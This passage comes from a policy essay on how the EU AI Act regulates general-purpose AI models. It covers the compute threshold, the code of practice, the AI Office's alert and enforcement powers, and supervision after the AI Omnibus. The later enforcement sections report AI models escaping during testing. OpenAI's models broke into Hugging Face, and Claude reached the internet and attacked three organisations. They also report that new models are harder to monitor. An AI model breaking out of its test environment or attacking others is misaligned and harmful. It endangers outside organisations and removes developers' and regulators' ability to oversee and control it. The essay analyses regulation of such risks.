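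Another objection is that the threshold departs from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a product does and leave the method to its maker. Developers of two equally capable models can have different duties because one trained its model more efficiently. Under the Act, however, the threshold only creates a presumption, which a developer can rebut, and the Commission can designate additional models. These procedures are meant to correct unfair cases, but they create more work for developers and the Commission.

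A deeper difficulty is defining systemic risk, for which the threshold is a proxy. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act institutionalises uncertainty about these models instead of resolving it, and that "systemic risk" has become a flexible legal category with no firm content. The dispute over the threshold supports this, because the Act is unclear on whether systemic risk is relative or absolute. The Act judges high-impact capabilities against the most advanced models of the day, so as those improve, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations falls behind and ought to leave the upper tier. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon remains dangerous even after a competitor releases a better one. The Commission should therefore keep raising the threshold if systemic risk is relative, but leave it where it is, or even lower it as training methods improve,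 if the risk is absolute.

Many models now exceed the compute threshold. Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, from a dozen developers, and 22 more that it could not confidently rule out. The Commission had written in March 2025 that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk. The newest models in Epoch AI's count date from mid-2025, so the total is probably much higher by now, although not all of these models are necessarily on the EU market. One of them, xAI's Grok-3, used an estimated 46 times the threshold. Epoch AI separately projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

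Lobbyists asked for a higher threshold in 2025, calling the existing one too blunt. The Commission has not raised it, and the Act still contained the original figure on 27 July 2026, after the AI Omnibus had amended other parts of it. The guidelines offer some relief case by case. When a developer contests its model's classification, the Commission considers how far the model exceeds the threshold and whether it is among the most advanced at the time of notification. The developer of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a much better case in 2026 than it would have had when GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was new.

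Orssich is not known to have commented publicly on the number. Her 2021 lecture and interview predate it, and her chapter gives no figure. The closest passage is a list of the AI Office's tasks in her contribution to the volume by Raue and colleagues. These tasks include developing benchmarks for "evaluating capabilities and reach" and classifying models with systemic risks. Those benchmarks could reduce the need to count operations. Ten months after she spoke in Trier, the Commission still called a compute threshold the most suitable approach "at present" for identifying general-purpose models in its guidelines, and promised to keep looking for alternatives.

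## Codes of practice, risk alerts and supervision by the AI Office

When Orssich spoke in Trier in September 2024, the duties for general-purpose AI models would not apply for another ten months, so her chapter describes enforcement that had not yet begun. She expected codes of practice to be a "central tool" for working out the details. She also expected an alert system to allow quick intervention, and national authorities to supervise AI systems while the EU supervised the models. Her expectation about codes of practice has since held up better than the other two.

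### How outsiders wrote the code

Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice covering the duties of both tiers. The office may invite providers to take part, and civil society groups, academics and companies further down the supply chain may support the work. If no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, so developers could not avoid detailed rules by stalling.

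In the volume by Raue and colleagues, Orssich lists "drawing up" the codes among the AI Office's own tasks, in cooperation with developers, scientists and other experts. In practice, the office organised the process and outsiders wrote the code. The opening plenary was on 30 September 2024, three days after the Trier conference ended. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, ran four working groups and published three drafts, on which about 1,000 participants could comment. They delivered the finished code on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

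The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for documenting a model. In the copyright chapter, signatories promise, among other things, that their crawlers will obey machine-readable opt-outs and will not get around paywalls. The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, covers only models with systemic risk. Its signatories commit to write a framework for handling such risks and to send the AI Office a report on each model they release. They must also notify the office of serious incidents within fixed periods, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

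Orssich was right that the code would add detail to the rules. Article 55, for example, doesn't specify who in a company should manage systemic risks. Under Commitment 8, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains, a provider must assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It must also give the people concerned enough staff, money, information and computing power. A year later, parts of the code needed more detail too, and the report provides a legal analysis of how to interpret this commitment, with a checklist for providers.

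### What a signature is worth

A code of practice has less legal force than a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows such a standard has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities treat it as compliant on the points the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance but gets no such presumption. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the code as adequate on 1 August 2025. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, but it can still find that a signatory broke the law. Orssich distinguishes between the two instruments, mentioning the presumption only for standards on high-risk systems.

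Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among some two dozen early signatories of the code. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Both decisions were lawful, because a provider may comply with the Act by other adequate means.

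That may not leave much freedom. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If he is right, the code also serves as a checklist for the companies that rejected it, and Meta gained less by refusing to sign than it may have hoped.

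Orssich's plural "codes of practice" could cause confusion, because there is a separate voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content. That code had more than 180 signatories by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It concerns the transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and image generators, and signing it is not evidence that a provider meets its duties for the underlying model.

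### Complaints about the drafting

Orssich's phrase "industry and experts" leaves out civil society, which took part but felt outnumbered. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access, including their own workshops with the chairs. The Commission had justified those workshops by calling the developers the main addressees of the code. That is a reasonable ground for consulting them closely, because a voluntary code is useless if no developer signs it. But because the code was voluntary, the companies could also threaten not to sign, which gave them leverage they would not have had over a law.

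In March 2025 several of the Act's negotiators, including the MEP Brando Benifei, protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about the third draft of the code. The draft made assessing some risks, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy, largely optional. The negotiators called it undemocratic to use a code to narrow what Parliament and the Council had agreed in law.

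In the final version, the chairs gave the legislators part of what they wanted. Signatories must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including those to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, but providers still have a good deal of discretion in deciding whether these other risks are systemic.

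Developers had the opposite worry, and in early July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause and no grace period. The Commission kept to this for general-purpose models, although it promised the code's signatories some leniency in the first year and could not fine anyone until August 2026. Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for the pause.

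Organisations of authors, performers and publishers also objected, finding too weak the same copyright chapter that xAI refused to sign as too strict. The chairs could hardly have satisfied both, and the disagreement doesn't by itself show that they struck the right balance.

### Alerts and the powers behind them

Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the upper tier. The panel has to identify the provider's contact point, describe the facts and give its reasons. After informing the AI Board, the AI Office may investigate but is not obliged to.

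The office's powers come from four further articles:

- **Request information (Article 91).** The office can demand documents and answers from a provider.
- **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the answers are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access through a programming interface or to the source code.
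- **Require measures (Article 93).** The Commission can tell the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk about which an evaluation has raised serious concern. It can also restrict the model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market.
- **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company with a turnover of €40 billion could thus face a fine of up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the ceiling would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover would be only €3 million. A provider can be fined for breaching its duties, giving misleading answers or denying access to its model.

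None of these powers depends on an alert. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that they took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission had appointed the scientific panel's members only that June, according to its news item of 25 November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, the experts were still working out the scope of their first projects, on subjects such as cyber risk and loss of control.

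No qualified alert is publicly known. The panel has so far helped less formally. After a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The first big test of early warning came in July, before the powers applied, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. OpenAI had signed the code, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but whether the limit covers an accident during testing is debatable.

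Orssich's description is more accurate if "alert system" means every channel through which a warning can reach the AI Office. That would include the providers' own incident reports and the three tools that the Commission opened in August, which 高 lists: one for complaints from the public, one for companies that build on a model, and one for whistleblowers. Even on this reading, "centred around" is too strong, because the AI Office's enforcement in 2026 has relied on its power to ask questions, and an event already in the news prompted the most pointed ones.

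### Who supervises what after the Omnibus

Orssich writes that national authorities oversee AI systems "while the EU level is responsible for governing general-purpose AI models". This was a good but inexact summary of the 2024 Act, because Article 75 already gave the AI Office power to supervise a system if the same provider had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it was based on. National authorities were generally responsible for systems, however, and the Act did not clearly separate their powers from the AI Office's.

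The AI Omnibus, part of the wider Digital Omnibus package, changed which AI systems the AI Office supervises. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would have made the Office solely responsible for systems built on the same provider's model, except in regulated products such as medical devices, and also for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament gave the amended law final approval in June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Under the adopted law, the AI Office supervises certain systems built on the same provider's model.

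If a small firm builds a hiring tool on an OpenAI model, a national authority is responsible for the tool and the AI Office for the model. If OpenAI builds a system on its own model, the AI Office can be responsible for both. This makes sense because one company holds the evidence about both, and a fault in one may explain a failure in the other. The division of responsibility Orssich describes now depends partly on who built the system, and the systems that move to the AI Office include some of the most widely used.

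The change also reduces the EU's reliance on national authorities that were slow to get ready. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline had been August 2025. The Omnibus also gave national authorities more time by postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems in regulated products.

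The procedure for the AI Office's new role was still in draft in late 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supported the Commission's proposed rules for cases against AI systems but asked for better protection of third parties who supply information.

Describing supervision as having two levels is still a simplification. For example, the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, so a different team in the Commission examines some of its risks to elections and minors. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface argues that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act cannot replace each other and that the two teams should connect their risk assessments (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

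### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

More specific requests followed in October. They concerned the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's Claude, which had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

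In November the Commission asked for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Critics found this too slow. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German MEP from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Nearly ten weeks passed between the start of the AI Office's powers and the news of the October requests. That is not unusual for a regulator opening an inquiry, but it is hard to reconcile with Orssich's promise of a system that can "quickly address risks as they arise".

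Staffing is part of the explanation. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the office's enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 in September. They have to check the work of companies with far more staff and computing power. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and invited outside experts to a workshop on evaluating models with systemic risk (European Commission, *Call for participants*).

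The shortage matters because the upper tier depends heavily on what providers report about themselves. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, joined by two MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and evaluation results. They also urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market, Uuk reports.

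More staff would not settle whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (The News International, 2026). But *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both companies' models escaped during tests.

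The Commission can answer by pointing to Article 55, which covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use, and to its own guidelines, which count the main training run as part of a model's life. This seems the better reading for a model that was already on the market or later reached it, since a provider could otherwise ignore a danger until release. The argument is weaker for a research model that the company never released, because the exemption would mean little if it did not cover such a model.

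Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.
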